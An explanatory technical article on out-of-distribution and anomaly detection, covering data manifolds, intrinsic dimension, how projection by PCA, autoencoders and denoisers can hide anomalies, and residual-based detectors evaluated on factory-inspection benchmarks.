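# On-manifold and off-manifold anomalies in out-of-distribution detection

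## What does it mean for an input to lie on or off the data manifold?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. A network trained to read handwritten digits returns a digit even when given a photograph of a shoe, so engineers add a detector to flag such inputs. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). Researchers call OOD data near-OOD when they closely resemble the training data, as handwritten letters resemble digits, and far-OOD when they clearly differ from it, as the shoe does.

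OOD describes where an input comes from, while "anomaly" describes a single input. *Finding Pegasus* (Nathan, Nikolaou and Lahav, 2025) adopts a standard definition of an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. Somebody has to supply that concept, so a shoe can be an anomaly among digits but normal in a shop's catalogue.

Many detectors are based on the assumption that normal data lie along a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, inside a much larger space. An abnormal input may lie off this surface, or on it in a region that normal data do not occupy. A detector built for one of these cases can miss the other entirely.

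### Images as points

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, is a set of such points. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for the ImageNet collection, has 150,528 coordinates. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their points.

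Nearly every point in pixel space looks like static, so choosing pixel values at random will practically never produce a digit or a face. Few of the possible changes to a real image produce another realistic one. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) notes that a natural image still looks natural if its background changes colour, whereas random changes to its pixels just look like noise. One cause is that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) plots the brightness of two adjacent pixels across 100 small photographs, and the points cluster along the diagonal, which means that one value nearly determines the other.

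According to the manifold hypothesis, which generalises this observation, high-dimensional data concentrate on or near a manifold of far fewer dimensions. A manifold is a smooth object of any dimension, such as a curve or a surface, that looks flat up close. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) give the usual vocabulary in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the manifold near any given point, and the ambient dimension is the dimension of the surrounding space. Tangent directions run along the manifold, and normal directions are perpendicular to it. This geometric sense of "normal" is unrelated to normal data.

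*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a simple example, the artificial data set dSprites, whose images show a square, an ellipse or a heart at varying size, rotation and position. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but once the shape is known, four numbers (size, rotation and two position coordinates) determine every pixel. The images of each shape therefore form their own four-dimensional manifold. Size and the two position coordinates each vary between two limits, while rotation closes on itself like a circle.

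### How many dimensions do real images have?

For real photographs nobody knows the list of underlying factors, so researchers estimate its length from the data. The older methods count neighbours. Double the radius around a point on a curve and about twice as many data points fall inside; on a surface, about four times as many; on a d-dimensional manifold, 2ᵈ times. The distances from a point to its nearest neighbours therefore carry information about d. If Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the common maximum-likelihood estimate from k neighbours is

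d̂ = (k − 1) / Σ log(Tₖ / Tⱼ), with the sum running over j = 1, …, k − 1.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this formula to estimate an intrinsic dimension of 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on k, and 7 to 13 for MNIST. They checked the method on dog pictures from an image generator with all but ten of its inputs fixed, and the estimates settled around ten.

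These figures are probably too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that neighbour-based estimates fall further below the true dimension as it rises, so an estimator's accuracy at ten dimensions is little evidence that it is accurate at a hundred. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator that recovers the dimension of spheres where older ones underestimate it, and that also gives higher values on MNIST. For single digits, the new estimator and three older ones give values between 13 and 31.

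Another family of estimates comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. If we nudge a point on the manifold slightly in a random direction, a good denoiser pushes it back towards the manifold, along normal directions. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) counts the independent directions that these corrections span and subtracts that number from the ambient dimension to get d. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) follows the same approach and reports values from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2. Even these estimates vary between sources. That paper reports 104 dimensions for the digit 9, while *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes 152.

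For the most studied image collection in the field, estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten. All of them are well below 784, which is what matters for anomaly detection, but they vary too much to rely on any particular value.

Some of the disagreement is about scale. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, add noise of size σ to an image and measure how badly the best possible model predicts that noise. Along a normal direction the clean data do not vary, so the model can recover the noise exactly. Along a tangent direction it cannot tell noise from real variation, and each such direction adds one unit of squared error. The total error is then d. Real data have some thickness τ in the normal directions, however, and with n for the ambient dimension the smallest possible error becomes

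d + (n − d) · τ² / (σ² + τ²).

When the added noise is much larger than the thickness, the second term disappears and the estimate is d. When the two are equal, half of the normal directions count as dimensions of the data. When the noise is much smaller, the estimate rises to n. Similarly, a pencil line looks like a curve from across the room and a strip of graphite under a lens. For cat pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, the estimated dimension was zero at the coarsest noise level. At the finest, it was close to 16,384, which is the full size of the generator's compressed image code but under 8.4 per cent of the number of pixel values.

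In *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), a network working on image patches of 768 values performed well when its target was the clean image, but failed catastrophically when its target was a noisy quantity that fills the whole space. We would expect this difference if clean images had few degrees of freedom.

The hypothesis still has serious critics, who object mostly to the word "manifold". *Computing Diffusion Geometry* notes that three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because the junction never looks like a straight line however close one gets. Schulte and Rügamer cite experimental support for the view that different classes of image may lie on separate manifolds of different dimension. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) report in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that the dimension they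 measure around an image varies substantially with the image's content, which they present as contrary to the assumption that images occupy a low-dimensional manifold at all.

Photographs probably do not lie on a single smooth surface of one fixed dimension. Anomaly detection can rely on a weaker claim, that normal data fill a tiny part of the space and that most directions lead out of it. However, a model with a fixed number of coordinates will have too few for some images and too many for others.

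### Two ways to learn a manifold

A model usually learns a manifold by encoding and decoding inputs. The encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, its latent coordinates, and the decoder turns that list back into a full-size input. The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and the reproduction. The learned manifold is the set of points that the model reproduces with little error.

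Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest case. It computes the mean μ of the training data and finds the M perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix W, encoding an input x gives z = Wᵀ(x − μ), and decoding gives x̂ = μ + Wz, the nearest point to x on a flat M-dimensional sheet through the mean. This makes PCA a projection in the strict sense, because it maps every input onto the sheet and leaves points already on it unchanged. The sheet extends infinitely in all M directions, far beyond the training data.

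An autoencoder replaces the two matrix operations with neural networks. The encoder typically squeezes the input through a narrow middle layer of M numbers, the bottleneck, and training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction error on the training data is small. Because the networks can be non-linear, the learned manifold can be curved, which can reduce the number of coordinates needed. According to earlier astronomy work that Nathan and colleagues review, PCA needed about 50 components to effectively represent the non-linear features of galaxy spectra, such as those of quasars, while a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of the same design, reconstructed spectra from a large sky survey well with six latent coordinates.

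Training rewards an ordinary autoencoder for reproducing normal data accurately, but its behaviour away from those data is largely unconstrained, as Bauer (2026) stresses in *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*. The learned manifold can therefore differ from the normal support, the region where normal data occur. Koulakis and Seibold measure the gap between a true manifold and a learned one by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the other set. A model can reproduce every normal point perfectly and still score badly on this measure, because its manifold can extend beyond the normal data.

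### Where an anomaly can be

Suppose normal data lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (0, 0). An autoencoder learns to encode each point as an angle and to decode each angle as a point on the circle. The decoder also accepts angles that were absent from the training data, so the learned manifold is the whole circle, including the lower half, where there are no normal data. The model reconstructs any point as the nearest point on the circle, and the reconstruction error is the distance between the two.

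An anomaly can then be in three places.

- **Outside the learned manifold.** The centre of the circle has a reconstruction error of 1. It is an off-manifold anomaly: it lies at a clear distance from the learned manifold, and the model reproduces it poorly.
- **On the learned manifold but outside the normal support.** The lowest point of the circle, (0, −1), has a reconstruction error of zero. Only its angle gives it away, since no normal point has an angle anywhere near it. It is an on-manifold anomaly: the model reproduces it well, but it lies where normal data are rare or absent.
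- **Inside the normal support.** The point (0.6, 0.8) sits among normal data, and geometry has no complaint against it. It may still be wrong in meaning, like a perfectly ordinary X-ray filed under another patient's name.

Points inside the normal support can also be rare. If one normal point in a thousand falls within the last few degrees of the arc, a point there is unusual but still normal. The probabilistic definition that Nathan and colleagues cite would count it as an anomaly if its probability density under normal data is below a chosen level. Bauer counts the flagging of rare but normal samples as a recognised fault of existing methods. The geometry doesn't determine whether a detector should flag such a point, because that depends on the application. An astronomer looking for new objects may want to see it, but a factory that would have to scrap a good part does not.

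*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes image data as concentrating "near rather than exactly on" a manifold. Sensor noise would similarly spread the half circle into a thin band, so "on the manifold" has to mean within a tolerance. If the noise moves points off the circle by 0.02 on average, a tolerance of 0.06 would accept nearly all normal points and still reject the centre by a wide margin. Whether to reject a point with an error of 0.07 is a matter of judgement.

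The choice of model matters more than the tolerance. The table gives the reconstruction errors that the same three points would have under four models if the normal data were spread evenly over the half circle.

| Model | Learned manifold | Centre (0, 0) | Lowest point (0, −1) | Highest point (0, 1), a normal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that accepts any angle | Whole circle | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
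| Autoencoder that fits only the data | Upper half circle | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.00 |
| PCA with one component | Horizontal line at height 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| PCA with two components | Whole plane | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Whether a point is off-manifold depends on the model. The lowest point is on-manifold for the first autoencoder and off-manifold for the second, although the point and the data are the same. PCA with one component fits the arc poorly because it can only fit a straight line. It gives the centre an error of 0.64, the same as the normal points at the two ends of the arc, so no cut-off on the error can reject the centre and keep the ends. PCA with two components reproduces the entire plane, so that model has no off-manifold anomalies.

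Authors also disagree about what the label should describe. Nathan and colleagues name anomalies after the detector that finds them. Methods that look for isolated points among the latent coordinates find on-manifold anomalies, and methods that use reconstruction error find off-manifold ones. A point can be both. For example, (0, −2) has a reconstruction error of 1 and an angle that no normal point shares, so both kinds of detector would flag it. Bauer defines a structural anomaly as any point off the manifold of normal data, regardless of whether a trained model can reproduce it. The lowest point of the circle is off the manifold by that definition, because no normal data lie there.

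Both usages are coherent, but naming anomalies by detector makes the label depend on the search method, and naming them by the normal data alone doesn't distinguish cases where a model reproduces an anomaly without error. Defining both terms relative to the learned manifold identifies those cases and gives (0, −2) a single label, off-manifold. A detector matched to the label can still fail, because projection can map an off-manifold point into the middle of the normal data.

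### How to judge a detector

A detector usually gives each input a score, with higher scores for more suspicious inputs. The user picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. A flagged input that is actually normal is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 normal inputs and 50 anomalies, and a detector flags 100 inputs, of which 40 are anomalies. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are anomalies, here 40 of 100, or 0.40. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

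F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.53. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs flagged, here 60 of 1,000, or 6 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on how common anomalies are. With only 5 anomalies among the 1,000 normal inputs, the same detector at the same threshold would catch about 4 and raise 60 false alarms, so precision would drop from 0.40 to about 0.06. Precision and F1 are therefore not comparable across test sets with different shares of anomalies.

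AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both this dependence and the choice of a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

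On the half circle, with the first autoencoder and no noise, reconstruction error has an AUROC of 1 for anomalies near the centre. For anomalies on the empty half, the AUROC is 0.5 because they and the normal points all score zero. An AUROC below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal points. With one-component PCA, anomalies packed tightly around (0, 0.64) lie almost exactly on the fitted line and score lower than nearly every normal point, so the AUROC is close to 0.

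## Why can an abnormal input look normal after projection onto the manifold?

Projection keeps an input's position along the manifold and removes everything else. If an anomaly differs from normal data only in the part removed, its projection can land in the middle of the normal data. PCA is the easiest example because we can work through every step by hand.

### What PCA keeps and what it discards

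If x is an input with the training mean already subtracted, PCA encodes it as z = Wᵀx and decodes it as Wz = WWᵀx. The columns of W, the directions that PCA keeps, are perpendicular and have length 1, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. With P as shorthand for WWᵀ, any input splits into two parts:

x = Px + (x − Px).

The first part lies in the PCA plane. The second part, the residual, is perpendicular to the plane, and its length is the reconstruction error. Encoding the residual on its own gives

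Wᵀ(x − Px) = Wᵀx − WᵀWWᵀx = Wᵀx − Wᵀx = 0,

so the residual contributes nothing to the latent coordinates.

If r is any vector perpendicular to the plane, then Wᵀr = 0, so x + r has the same latent coordinates as x, however long r is. With 784 pixels and 30 components, the inputs that share one set of latent coordinates fill a space of 754 dimensions. Any detector that uses only the latent coordinates must give all of these inputs the same score. Nathan and colleagues define an anomaly as undetectable in the latent representation if even an imaginary expert with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of that representation could not pick it out.

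### The winged horse

Nathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary data set of horses described by height and weight, which are strongly correlated. It includes two extreme animals. Eohippus, an ancestor of the horse, stood 20 to 30 centimetres high, and Sampson, thought to be the biggest horse ever, stood 2.2 metres at the shoulder. They add a third feature, the number of pairs of wings, which is zero for every horse except Pegasus.

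Reducing the three features to two with PCA gives a plane that almost coincides with the height-weight plane. Eohippus and Sampson already lie close to it, so they stay at the far ends of the herd, where a search for isolated points should find them. Pegasus has average height and weight, so once the projection removes its wings, it lies among the most ordinary horses, and only its reconstruction error shows that it is abnormal.

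We can put numbers on this. Standardise height and weight so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. Replace the wing count with a wing measurement that varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05 in ordinary horses, independently of height and weight. Fitting PCA to the ordinary horses gives three directions:

- **Size**, (1, 1, 0)/√2, has variance ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9.
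- **Build**, (1, −1, 0)/√2, has variance ½(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.1.
- **Wings**, (0, 0, 1), has variance 0.05² = 0.0025.

With two components, PCA keeps size and build. Horses vary far more in size than in build, so a fair measure of how unusual a position is divides each squared coordinate by its variance:

squared latent distance = z₁²/1.9 + z₂²/0.1.

For ordinary horses this averages 2. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, only one horse in a hundred exceeds 9.2.

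A giant horse at (4, 4, 0) has z₁ = 8/√2 = 5.66 and z₂ = 0. Its residual is 0 and its squared latent distance is 32/1.9 = 16.8, so it is a clear on-manifold anomaly.

Pegasus, at (0.2, 0.1, 1), has z₁ = 0.3/√2 = 0.21 and z₂ = 0.1/√2 = 0.07. Its squared latent distance is 0.045/1.9 + 0.005/0.1 = 0.07, so about 96 per cent of ordinary horses are further from the centre than Pegasus. Its residual is 1, or 20 times the standard deviation of the wing measurement.

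A tall but very light horse at (2, −2, 0) has z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. Its squared latent distance is 8/0.1 = 80. Its straight-line distance from the centre is only half the giant's, but it breaks the usual relation between height and weight.

### Heavy wings and other changes to the example

Projection hides Pegasus only because its wings are weightless. Nathan and colleagues point out that heavy wings would raise its total weight and move its projection away from the normal inputs. If the wings add three standard deviations to its weight, Pegasus moves to (0.2, 3.1, 1). Its squared latent distance becomes 5.445/1.9 + 4.205/0.1 = 44.9, while its residual is still 1, so both kinds of detector would find it. Wings that add 1.4 standard deviations are just enough to bring the squared latent distance to the one-in-a-hundred level. In general, projection hides an anomaly when its unusual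 feature has little correlation with the features that projection keeps.

The number of components matters just as much. The table gives each horse's squared latent distance, followed by its residual.

| Horse | One component | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant (4, 4, 0) | 16.8 and 0 | 16.8 and 0 | 16.8 and 0 |
| Pegasus (0.2, 0.1, 1) | 0.02 and 1.00 | 0.07 and 1.00 | 400 and 0 |
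| Tall and light (2, −2, 0) | 0 and 2.83 | 80 and 0 | 80 and 0 |

With one component, PCA keeps only size. The tall, light horse has a size coordinate of (2 − 2)/√2 = 0, so its projection lands at the centre of the data and it becomes an off-manifold anomaly. Pegasus also becomes harder to detect, because ordinary variation in build now adds to every horse's residual. The typical residual rises from 0.05 to √(0.1 + 0.0025) = 0.32, so Pegasus's residual of 1 is only about three times the typical value. With three components, PCA discards nothing, and Pegasus becomes an on-manifold anomaly with a very large latent distance.

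Even the choice of units can change which animals are off-manifold. If we standardise the wing measurement as well, its variance becomes 1 and Pegasus scores 20 on it. PCA with two components then keeps size and wings and drops build, so Pegasus is now on-manifold and the tall, light horse is off-manifold.

### Nearest points on a curved manifold

On a curved manifold, the nearest point on the manifold takes the place of Px, and the residual is perpendicular to the manifold at that point. If the manifold is a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, the points (0, 0.3) and (0, 1.9) both project to (0, 1), as does every point between them.

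Projection onto a manifold is well defined only where the nearest point is unique. The reach of a manifold is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on it. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) uses the classical result that a point moved off the manifold, perpendicular to it and by less than the reach, projects back to where it started. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because all its points are equally near its centre.

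Sharp bends reduce the reach. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) notes that separate branches that come close together also reduce it. Two parallel strands 0.4 apart have a reach of at most 0.2, even if they are straight. A small change to an input midway between them can switch its projection from one strand to the other.

### What an encoder discards

An autoencoder's encoder must discard information, even though the autoencoder does not compute nearest points. At every input, a smooth map from 784 numbers to 30 has at least 754 independent directions along which a tiny change leaves the output the same to first order. These directions are the same everywhere in PCA but can differ from one input to the next in a neural network.

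On the normal data, the encoder has to preserve the tangent directions, or the decoder could not rebuild the input. Ordinary training does not determine which directions the encoder discards away from the data. Take normal data on the upper half of the unit circle again, and suppose one encoder records a point's angle. Another records its horizontal coordinate u, and its decoder returns (u, √(1 − u²)). Both autoencoders reproduce every normal point perfectly, but the first discards distance from the centre and the second discards height.

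The first model maps an anomaly at (0.6, 0.2) to (0.95, 0.32), while the second maps it to (0.6, 0.8). The lowest point of the circle, (0, −1), has no error under the first model, but the second maps it to the top of the circle, in the middle of the normal data, with an error of 2. Both models have zero training error, so we can't use it to predict which anomalies each one will hide. Classifiers can lose information in a similar way when different inputs end up with nearly the same internal features, which is known as feature collapse.

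Bauer proposes training the map to discard what is abnormal in the input. Moving an image to the nearest point on the manifold may require small changes to every pixel, so for locating a scratch on a product, Bauer prefers a "conservative" projection, which changes as few pixels as possible. If the manifold is the line where height equals weight, the nearest point to the tall, light horse at (2, −2) is (0, 0), which changes both features. The conservative projection changes only one, and gives either (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Bauer's analysis has to assume that such ties don't occur.

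In practice, Bauer corrupts parts of normal images and trains a network to restore them. With enough capacity, the best network keeps the intact part unchanged and replaces the corrupted part with its average value given the intact part. If the horse's weight is the corrupted part, a height of 2 implies an average weight of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the network changes (2, −2) to (2, 1.8), which describes a large but plausible horse.

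Bauer considers it an advantage that large regions of input space map to similar points, because the network then has less to learn. This mapping helps a detector that compares the input with the output, because the difference between them reveals the anomaly. But it hides the anomaly from a detector that uses only the output's location.

### Why a denoiser moves inputs towards normal data

Bauer's network repairs damaged patches. Denoisers, the networks inside diffusion models, repair random noise, and there is an exact formula for what the best one does. Take a normal input x₀, add Gaussian noise of size σ to every coordinate to get x, and train a network to recover x₀ with the smallest squared error. Many clean inputs could have produced the same x, so the best answer is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. For N equally likely training examples x₁, …, x_N, this ideal denoiser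 returns

m(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with weights wᵢ proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²) and adding up to 1.

Every xᵢ is normal, so the output is always an average of normal inputs. An ideal denoiser for digits would turn a photograph of a shoe into a digit or a blend of digits.

Tweedie's formula expresses the same average without listing the examples:

m(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x).

Here p is the probability density of the noisy inputs, and ∇ log p is called the score, which is unrelated to a detector's anomaly score. The score is a vector that points in the direction where the log density rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the formula describes denoising as a single step of size σ² along the score.

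The proof starts from the density p, which is an average of Gaussian bumps centred on the clean inputs. The gradient of each bump is the bump times (xᵢ − x)/σ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by p gives the score, (m(x) − x)/σ². According to *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026), Robbins derived a version for single numbers and credited Tweedie with the first derivation, and Miyasawa found the formula independently.

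For Gaussian data, the noisy data have variance λ + σ² along a PCA direction with variance λ, and the score is −z/(λ + σ²). By the formula, denoising therefore multiplies the coordinate z by λ/(λ + σ²). For the horses with σ = 0.2, the factors are 0.98 for size, 0.71 for build and 0.06 for wings. Pegasus goes from (0.2, 0.1, 1) to (0.18, 0.11, 0.06), so the wings almost vanish and the rest of the horse hardly changes. The giant goes from (4, 4, 0) to (3.92, 3.92, 0). PCA keeps or drops each direction entirely, whereas a denoiser shrinks each one partially, and the noise level determines which directions are mostly kept.

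### When denoising approximates projection

Something similar happens on a curved manifold when the noise is low. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, quote an expansion of the score close to the manifold. If π(x) is the nearest point to x, substituting the expansion into Tweedie's formula gives

m(x) ≈ π(x) + σ² × (gradient of the log density along the manifold + a curvature term).

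The first term is the projection, and everything else shrinks with σ², which is 0.01 at σ = 0.1. A low-noise denoiser therefore moves an off-manifold input back to the manifold but barely adjusts for whether inputs at that point are common or rare, which is why the giant horse stayed almost where it was.

*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* similarly concludes that the denoiser's output changes as the input moves along the manifold but barely changes as it moves in the normal directions, so many inputs produce nearly the same output. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) splits the score into two perpendicular components, much as PCA splits an input. At low noise, the split is centred on the nearest point of the manifold, and at high noise, it follows a coarser approximation by flat tangent spaces.

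*Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the noise goes to zero, the ideal denoiser's output converges to the nearest point of the normal support. This holds for almost any data distribution and for every input that has only one nearest point. In high dimensions, the noise may not need to go to zero. *Model-free filtering in high dimensions via projection and score-based diffusions* (2025) proves that, as the number of dimensions grows, the probable clean inputs concentrate on the part of the manifold closest to x.

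Permenter and Yuan explain why removing noise from an input gives nearly the same result as projecting it onto the manifold when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. Noise of size σ in each of n coordinates has a total length of about σ√n, but only about √(d/n) of that length runs along a d-dimensional manifold. With n = 784 and d = 30, that is about a fifth, so most of the noise points away from the manifold. The result holds if σ√n is below roughly the manifold's reach. The argument covers normal inputs with random noise added, but an anomaly can differ from normal data in any direction, including along the manifold.

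### When it does not

The simplest example, from Wan and colleagues, has normal data consisting of two equally likely points, −1 and 1. The ideal denoiser then reduces to m(x) = tanh(x/σ²). With σ = 0.3, it maps an input of 0.5 to 1.00, the nearest normal point. With σ = 2, it maps the same input to 0.12, which is close to the mean of the data and far from both normal points.

High noise generally has this effect because it makes all the weights wᵢ nearly equal. Denoising at σ = 3 moves the giant horse, a clear on-manifold anomaly, to (0.70, 0.70, 0), which is an ordinary horse. Permenter and Yuan still count high-noise denoising as approximate projection because they measure the error relative to the input's distance from the data. If that distance is 50 times the data set's width, an error of one full width is only 2 per cent of the distance. This is accurate enough for a first step in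 generating an image, but not for identifying the nearest normal input.

Ties, where an input has more than one nearest normal point, are a problem at any noise level. In the two-point example, the denoiser returns 0 for an input of 0, which is not a normal value. In the half-circle example, the lowest point of the full circle, (0, −1), is equally far from the two ends of the arc, so at low noise an ideal denoiser returns their average, the centre of the circle, which is also off the manifold. Permenter and Yuan followed 10,000 runs of a diffusion sampler for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that the ideal denoiser stayed close to the true projection throughout. They concluded that such cases do not appear in practice, but their inputs came from the sampler, and an anomaly may not resemble those inputs.

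With a finite training set, the nearest point of the support is the nearest training example, so a perfect low-noise denoiser would replace even a new, normal digit with one from the training set. Real networks can avoid this because they are imperfect denoisers. Shen and colleagues found that the alignment between a network's learned score and the direction of projection rose quickly and levelled off early in training, before the network memorised individual examples.

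Inputs far from the training data are the most serious case for anomaly detection. The theory describes an ideal denoiser, and a trained network approximates it only on inputs like those it was trained on. At σ = 0.1 with 784 pixels, nearly every training input is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from a clean image. If a foreign image is 8 away from the nearest digit, training has done little to constrain the network's output for it.

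Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, found that real denoisers do not reliably pull abnormal images towards normal data. They gave pictures of house numbers to a diffusion model trained only on faces, and the model returned plausible house numbers at several noise levels, whereas an ideal denoiser would have returned faces.

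## How are off-manifold anomalies detected?

Projection hides Pegasus among ordinary horses, but the difference between Pegasus and its projection is the pair of wings. Detectors of off-manifold anomalies measure this difference, and most follow the same procedure:

1. Train a model f to reproduce normal data.
2. Run the test input x through the model to get f(x).
3. Compute the residual, x − f(x), and reduce it to one score, such as its length.
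4. Flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold chosen on normal data that the model did not train on.

The last step, setting the threshold, needs no examples of anomalies. If an engineer scores 1,000 held-out normal images and puts the threshold at the 50th-highest score, about 5 per cent of later normal images will cause false alarms, provided they come from the same source. Training images are a poor substitute for held-out ones, because a model tends to reproduce them slightly better than new ones.

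### The PCA residual

With PCA, f is the projection onto the fitted plane. Recent detectors apply PCA to features instead of raw pixels. Features are the numbers that a large pretrained vision network computes from an image. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) uses DINOv2, which cuts an image of 672 by 672 pixels into 2,304 patches and describes each with 1,536 numbers. It fits PCA to the patches of a few normal images and 30 rotated copies of each, and keeps enough components to cover 99 per cent of the variance. Each patch of a test image is scored by its squared residual, and the image's score is the average of the highest 1 per cent of its patch scores, about 23 patches.

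They tested the method on MVTec AD and VisA, two standard collections of factory-inspection images. MVTec AD has 15 categories of objects and textures, such as bottles and carpet, and VisA has 12. The training images show only flawless items, and some test images show defects, which annotators have outlined. With one normal image per category, the method reached an AUROC of 0.971 on MVTec AD and 0.932 on VisA.

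Varying the retained variance between 95 and 99 per cent made little difference, but keeping all of it reduced the AUROC to 0.456 and 0.353. A model that keeps every component reproduces every input, so only rounding errors remain in the residual, wherever the anomalies lie. The drop is therefore weak evidence that anomalies lie mainly outside the PCA plane, although Lendering and colleagues take it as confirmation. The good results at 99 per cent are better evidence for that claim.

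*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the single flat plane with several local ones, which can follow a curved manifold more closely. Both methods leave out the rotated copies for MVTec AD's transistors, because a transistor's orientation can be the defect, and adding rotated copies would make the detector treat every orientation as normal.

With so few normal images, the threshold is the least reliable part of the detector. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, examine a similar detector with k normal images. They score each image using a PCA model fitted to the others, then rank the test image's score among these k scores. The most extreme rank corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1/(k + 1), so four images cannot support a target below 20 per cent, and a 5 per cent target needs at least 19 images.

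A detector can exceed its target false-alarm rate in use even when that target is attainable. Thai and Nguyen set the threshold on four clean images, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, and added slight noise to the test images. On MVTec AD, 34.1 per cent of the normal images caused false alarms, while the corresponding tests on VisA gave fewer false alarms than intended. A high AUROC does not rule this out, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Noise that raises every score equally leaves the AUROC unchanged but pushes more normal images over a fixed threshold.

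### Training a network to repair damage

Ordinary training leaves an autoencoder free to reproduce defects as well. Bauer states the missing requirement as a condition on the model:

f(x) = x if and only if x lies on the manifold of normal data.

The "if" half requires the model to leave normal inputs unchanged, which ordinary training encourages, and the "only if" half requires it to change all other inputs. A model that copies every input satisfies the first half but cannot detect anomalies. When both halves hold, the manifold is exactly the set of points with zero residual.

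This condition is enough to detect an anomaly but not to locate it, because the model might also change normal pixels. The conservative projection avoids this by changing as few pixels as possible, and the pixels it changes are, by definition, the anomalous region.

That region is not always unique. Bauer, Nakajima and Müller (2022), in *Self-Supervised Training with Autoencoders for Visual Anomaly Detection*, give the example of binary strings in which two 1s may not be adjacent. The string 01011110 breaks this rule, and changing two digits can repair it in three ways: 01010100, 01001010 and 01010010. Each of the four adjacent 1s changes in at least one repair, but none changes in all three, so we cannot say which digits are wrong. Bauer et al. expect this ambiguity to be small in images.

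Nobody can compute the conservative projection directly, because the manifold is unknown. Bauer approximates it by training an autoencoder to repair artificial damage. The procedure takes a normal image x and pastes in part of an unrelated texture v:

x̃ = a ⊙ v + (1 − a) ⊙ x.

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask a is 0 where the image stays intact, 1 where the texture covers it completely, and in between where the texture is semi-transparent. The network receives the damaged image x̃ and has to return x. Its training loss is

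(1 − β)/|1 − a| · ‖(1 − a) ⊙ (f(x̃) − x)‖² + β/|a| · ‖a ⊙ (f(x̃) − x)‖²,

where |a| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term penalises changes to intact pixels, and the second penalises failure to restore damaged ones. Dividing by the two areas stops the intact area, which is usually much larger, from dominating the loss. With β = 0.5, the value that Bauer uses, and opaque damage on 1 per cent of the image, each damaged pixel counts 99 times as much as an intact one.

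### The best possible repair

As the tall, light horse illustrated, the best network copies the intact part and replaces the damaged part with its average value given the intact part. The proof is short. For one damaged image, the network has to commit to a single output, μ. Many normal images x could agree with the intact pixels, and the expected squared error, E‖μ − x‖², is smallest when μ is their average. On the intact pixels, all of these images match the input, so their average does too. On the damaged pixels,

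best repair = E[x on the damaged pixels | x = x̃ on the intact pixels].

Where the texture is semi-transparent, the damaged pixels still reveal something about the original, and the average also has to take this into account.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every input divides in exactly one way into intact and damaged pixels.
- The normal images have finite variance and well-defined conditional distributions.
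- The intact part of each damaged image could occur in a normal image.
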